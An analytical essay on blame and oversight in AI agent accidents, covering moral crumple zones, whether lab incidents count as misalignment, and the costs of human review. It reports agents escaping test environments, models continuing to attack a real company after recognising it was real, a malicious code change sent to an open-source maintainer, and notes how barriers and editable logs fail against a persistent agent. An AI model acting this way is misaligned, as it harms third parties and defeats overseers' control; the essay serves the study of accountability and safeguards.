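*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that in accidents with automated systems, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. Her main cases are Three Mile Island and Air France 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes and gave less attention to the control room or cockpit that had misled them.

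Meta's statement about its March 2026 accident fits the pattern quite closely. The spokesperson pointed to the bot label and to the checking that the employee had skipped, which made the employee responsible for the failure. Neither point explains why an agent could post an unapproved answer, or why one employee could open sensitive data to so many colleagues without a second approval. Amazon's phrase "user error" similarly places responsibility on the user, although Amazon did change its own procedures afterwards.

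Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada, told The Indian Express that companies switch between two accounts of their AI systems. In her account, a company describes its system as autonomous and surprising after a spectacular public failure, and itself as the worried guardian, but after a mundane failure it calls the system a mere tool and says an operator ignored the documentation. She calls this "responsibility laundering" because both accounts shift responsibility away from the company.

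If errors are certain to happen, designers should have planned for an operator's mistake, as road designers plan for rain. After an accident, investigators should therefore ask why one mistake was enough to cause it, rather than stop at blaming the operator. James Reason distinguished active errors from latent faults largely to push investigators towards that question.

A poorly designed oversight rule can still create a crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Suppose a company requires an engineer to approve every command, sends her 400 a day, and records her name beside each, including any that lead to disaster. It would be fair to blame her only if she had accurate information about the command, enough time to judge it, the authority to refuse it, and a refusal button that worked. In an eight-hour day, she would have just over a minute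 per command even if she did nothing else, which is too little time to judge anything complicated.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who have long been sceptical of claims that AI will escape control. According to The Indian Express, they argue in an essay that a company should be held responsible for harm its agents do, even if nobody intended it and even during internal testing, and that liability for ignoring basic safety rules would encourage investment in controls.

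A drawback of liability is that people who fear a lawsuit are less willing to write down a near miss. The armed forces in Sagan's history of nuclear accidents played down embarrassing events for similar reasons. Anthropic, by contrast, blamed nobody by name for its test breaches and said it would plan its repairs as if it alone were responsible, even though a misunderstanding with a contractor was involved. A regulator could combine the two approaches by penalising missing safeguards while protecting those who report near misses promptly, though no current AI law does this in any detail.

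### Accident or misalignment

Calling an incident an accident can also hide a problem in the model. Anthropic and OpenAI reached different conclusions about incidents that look fairly similar from the outside.

Anthropic considered its three breaches closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software and settings around a model. Anthropic had told the models in their prompt that they were offline, the models kept to their assigned task, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any of them was pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI, by contrast, concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. It also classed its agents' use of the German wiki as misalignment.

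Part of the difference is factual. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out of their test environment, while Anthropic's went through a connection that somebody had left open. Anthropic's reading is still too reassuring. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company in all four runs after recognising that the company was real, which a false statement in a prompt does not explain very well. Anthropic itself said that the line between the two kinds of failure isn't perfectly sharp, and that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. In later replays by AISI researchers, Mythos 5 kept attacking however many facts showed that its target was real, which makes the operational reading harder to defend for that model.

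Other observers warn against reading too much into such behaviour. Eryk Salvaggio, a Cambridge researcher, argues in a Tech Policy Press article summarised by The Indian Express that words such as "scheming" and "rogue" assume intentions that the behaviour may not establish. Narayanan and Kapoor say recent incidents have changed their minds on some points, because companies neglected basic controls more than they expected and agents became better at exploiting weak ones. But they note that the agents were still trying to finish their assigned tasks and that people could step in. They see little evidence so far that agents have lasting goals.

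Their observation is fair, but it doesn't rule out misalignment, which, as defined here, includes unintended methods as well as unintended aims. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer to complete an assigned exercise is pursuing an approved goal by an unacceptable method, and the harm to the stranger is the same whether or not the goal was approved.

One of OpenAI's measurements suggests that harmful behaviour often can't be explained by the model or the set-up alone. The company found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when models ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. Investigators can test for both causes by rerunning the same model in a corrected set-up and running a different model in the faulty one. If each change prevents the harm on its own, both the model and the set-up were causes, and a developer that repairs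 only one leaves in place the other, which could contribute to another failure.

Outsiders can rarely do these experiments, so companies mostly classify their own failures. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research did examine the Hugging Face breach, but Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms. The researchers had only a few days on site, and their review covered roughly a week of events and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for access. Companies can also benefit from either label. Calling a failure operational reassures customers about the model, and calling it misalignment makes it sound like a research problem that the whole industry shares.

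Some safeguards against accidents would also work against a misaligned model. Withholding a password, for example, restricts an agent whatever its aims. Other safeguards would work much less well. If two barriers have gaps in different places, a random error will seldom pass through both, but an agent that keeps searching may find one gap and then the other. Written instructions, an agent's own reports and any log it can edit are weaker still. The argument from human error and malfunction therefore supports a minimum level of oversight. Organisations that accept it have good reason to install barriers, and the possibility of misalignment is a reason to have somebody attack those barriers before an agent does.

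### Oversight is expensive and most harm so far was recoverable

The strongest practical argument against new safeguards is the record so far. People regained control in all six of the everyday accidents described above, and AISI found no real-world harm from its July tests. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the newsletter writer miclchen cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 as saying that current systems lack the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks, which the report defines narrowly, although they are improving in relevant areas. If the worst outcome is an afternoon spent restoring files, a company might sensibly prefer occasional accidents to safeguards that permanently slow its work.

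This is right for a good deal of work, since an approval step can remove most of the benefit of having an agent. But averages hide where the burdens and benefits of oversight fall, as an invented example shows.

A company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a year. In 2,000 of them, the agent does something irreversible, such as making a payment. A human review takes three minutes and costs $3. One task in 500 goes wrong, whether or not its action is reversible, and reviewers catch half of the errors. An irreversible error costs $20,000 on average, and a reversible one costs $50 to fix.

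| Tasks reviewed | Cost of review | Errors expected | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 irreversible ones | $6,000 | 4 | $40,000 |
| The other 98,000 | $294,000 | 196 | $4,900 |

Reviewing the irreversible tasks saves far more than it costs, but reviewing the rest wastes almost $290,000. A company that reviewed everything would spend $300,000 to prevent $44,900 of losses and might conclude that oversight isn't worth the money. Without any review, it would lose $80,000 a year on payments and similar actions, even though its agents would look 99.8% reliable.

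The calculations depend on correctly sorting tasks by whether they can be reversed, and this is the hard part. "Clear the cache" sounded reversible to the user who lost a whole drive of photographs. Treating an action as irreversible until someone has shown otherwise would be safer, though it would cause some unnecessary reviews in the first few weeks. The phased approach in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance would suit this, since it gives agents little access at first and widens it as evaluations justify.

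A company can also make an agent's actions easier to reverse. If it holds payments for an hour before sending them, many errors move from the expensive row of the table to the cheap one, and it can then review fewer payments. In such cases, better safeguards let agents work with less supervision, which partly removes the supposed trade-off between safety and speed.

The record of recovery is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some recoveries were due to good design, but others depended on luck or other people's care. In July, an open-source maintainer refused a malicious change from Mythos 5 that a less suspicious maintainer might have accepted. Companies have also mostly tried agents where mistakes do little damage, but that is changing. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, yet they note in the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical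 infrastructure and defence. Recoveries from errors in inboxes and prototypes are weak evidence of how recoverable an error in a power grid would be.

Stronger oversight does burden smaller research teams more. The Eurasia Review article acknowledges that protected logs, independent tests and careful reports require expertise these teams may not have, and it suggests common templates and shared testing facilities to spread the work. The simplest measures, such as a separate database or a read-only login, require neither templates nor shared facilities.
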